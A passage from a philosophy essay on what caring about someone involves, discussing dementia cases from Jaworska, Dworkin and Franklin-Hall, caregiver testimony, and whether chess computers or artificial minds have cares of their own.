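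The same conclusion is harder to accept about unpleasant feelings. Suppose a medicine makes a dog feel wretched, but not about anything in particular. According to the essays, intense suffering seizes attention and produces desires that do have objects, such as a desire for the feeling to stop. But suppose the feeling is mild and the dog doesn't want anything done about it. A vet who cared about the dog would still have some reason to change the medicine, and her reason would be how the dog feels, not anything it cares about. This is compatible with the thesis, which says only that caring about an agent partly consists in sharing its cares.

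### People who can no longer plan

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that people with dementia may still have values even when they can no longer plan how to live by them. Packard (2023), in *Marginal Agents*, retells Jaworska's example of Mrs. Rogoff, an excellent cook who took great pride in her skill. Mrs. Rogoff developed dementia in her early eighties, and her housekeeper, Fran, took over the cooking. This always upset Mrs. Rogoff, so Fran gave her small jobs in the kitchen.

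Fran couldn't have given Mrs. Rogoff what she wanted by cooking better meals, because Mrs. Rogoff wanted to do the cooking herself. Raz calls this an agency goal. Fran might have calmed Mrs. Rogoff by telling her that she, Mrs. Rogoff, had already made dinner, but that would have been like telling Jonas that his dead bees were thriving. The small jobs let Mrs. Rogoff do some real cooking.

Jaworska was replying to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin distinguished our interest in pleasant experiences from our "critical interests", which concern what makes a life good, such as achievement and close relationships. He held that these things make a person's life better only if she sees their value, and that it is good for her to live by her own convictions. Someone with severe dementia no longer has a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin thought we should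 follow the convictions she held earlier.

Suppose a professor who values her intellect signs a document refusing life-prolonging treatment if she ever develops dementia. Years later she has dementia, no longer cares about her intellect, and enjoys music and the garden. If she has lost the capacity for autonomy, Dworkin would follow the document.

Jaworska replies that people can value things without having a view of their whole lives. They need only be able to give some reason why a thing is worthwhile and recognise that they could be wrong about it. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she points out that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, having values and acting on them in complicated circumstances. Dementia can destroy the second ability while leaving the first, and a carer can then help the person act on the values she still has, as Fran did.

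If caring about an agent means sharing her cares, Jaworska is right about Mrs. Rogoff. Cooking still mattered to her, whether or not she could say how it fitted into her life as a whole. It is harder to say what a carer should do about things that no longer matter to a person.

### When past and present cares conflict

*Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) discusses two less drastic cases. Mr. Amato lives contentedly in a care home, where he walks around half undressed and has little privacy in his room. The staff don't worry about it because he doesn't seem to mind, but his children know that he used to consider privacy part of living with dignity. Ms. Bell takes real joy in giving away heirlooms that she used to want to keep in the family. When her daughter reminds her of this, she usually makes a joke and changes the subject.

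The Presentist Model, as Franklin-Hall calls it, holds that a person's former values can't affect what is good for him now. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, for instance, thinks it is nonsense to say that privacy affects the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments. Dworkin and Jaworska both judge what is good for a person by his present outlook until he loses a certain capacity, and only then turn to his past values. For Dworkin, this is the capacity to view one's life as a whole, while Jaworska, in her later work, requires only the capacity to care. Franklin-Hall objects that neither explains why past values should start to count exactly when that capacity is lost.

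Franklin-Hall proposes considering a person's values one at a time. On this view, someone has revised an old value only if he can still understand what he used to value and why. If he can't, the old value still counts as his own latest judgment on the matter, even if he now enjoys simpler things.

This fits what the thesis implies about Jonas. If he gave up the bees for the cello, Mara would lose her reason to worry about the bees, because he would have chosen to stop caring about them. Suppose instead that at eighty-three he no longer knows what a hive is, and he tears pages out of the hillside records to make paper boats. He hasn't decided that fifteen years of records are worthless, so Mara can still want to save them for his sake, just as she would find a home for his bees if he died. She can also share his care for the boats by bringing him old newspapers to fold instead.

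Many everyday conflicts have solutions like this. The staff could help Mr. Amato do up his shirt without spoiling his day. When there is no such solution, Mara should consider how much Jonas would suffer if she honoured his earlier care. If he wept whenever anyone took the record book away, she should probably let him have it, because otherwise he would be suffering for something he could no longer understand.

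The professor's case is much harder, because withholding treatment could take away everything she now cares about. Franklin-Hall sets such cases aside because they raise further moral questions. The professor may have had a right to decide in advance, which could be a reason to follow the document. But a carer who followed it would act against all her present cares for the sake of one she no longer has. If she is content, that is a strong reason to treat her.

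The carer also has to know what the person cares about now. In *A Case for Caregiver Testimony about the Cognitively Disabled*, Chan (2025) argues that good caregivers are unusually well placed to judge how the people they look after are doing. Chan notes that people often dismiss what caregivers say on behalf of those who can't speak for themselves, because they doubt the caregivers' expertise or think love has blinded them. Fran knew how much cooking meant to Mrs. Rogoff, while a visiting doctor might have seen only an agitated old woman.

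### Systems with goals but no cares

What Helm calls "mere intentional systems", such as chess-playing computers, have goals but no cares, so nobody can share their cares. Suppose Mara's father has an old chess computer that he keeps running with spare parts. He can care about it much as Helm cares about his favourite pitcher, and he might refuse to exchange it for a better one. He might also hope that it beats the neighbour's. But he wouldn't be sharing a care with it, because it doesn't care about winning. If he reprogrammed it to lose as fast as possible, it would have a new goal, and the change wouldn't be bad for it.

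As with the pitcher, what counts as doing well for the computer depends on how its owner thinks of it. The three-week-old baby may have no cares to share either, but pain is bad for her no matter how her father thinks of her. So one can care about a being for its own sake even if it doesn't yet care about anything.

Exactly which beings have cares isn't settled. On the view in the essays on radical empathy, an artificial mind that consciously approved and disapproved of things would count as having them, even if it could feel neither pleasure nor suffering. On Helm's account, such a mind wouldn't care about anything, because caring requires emotion. The same question came up about the woman who looked after her father for years without ever being disposed to feel anything about him. Anyone who thinks she cared about him needs some reason other than a lack of emotions to deny that the artificial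 mind cares.
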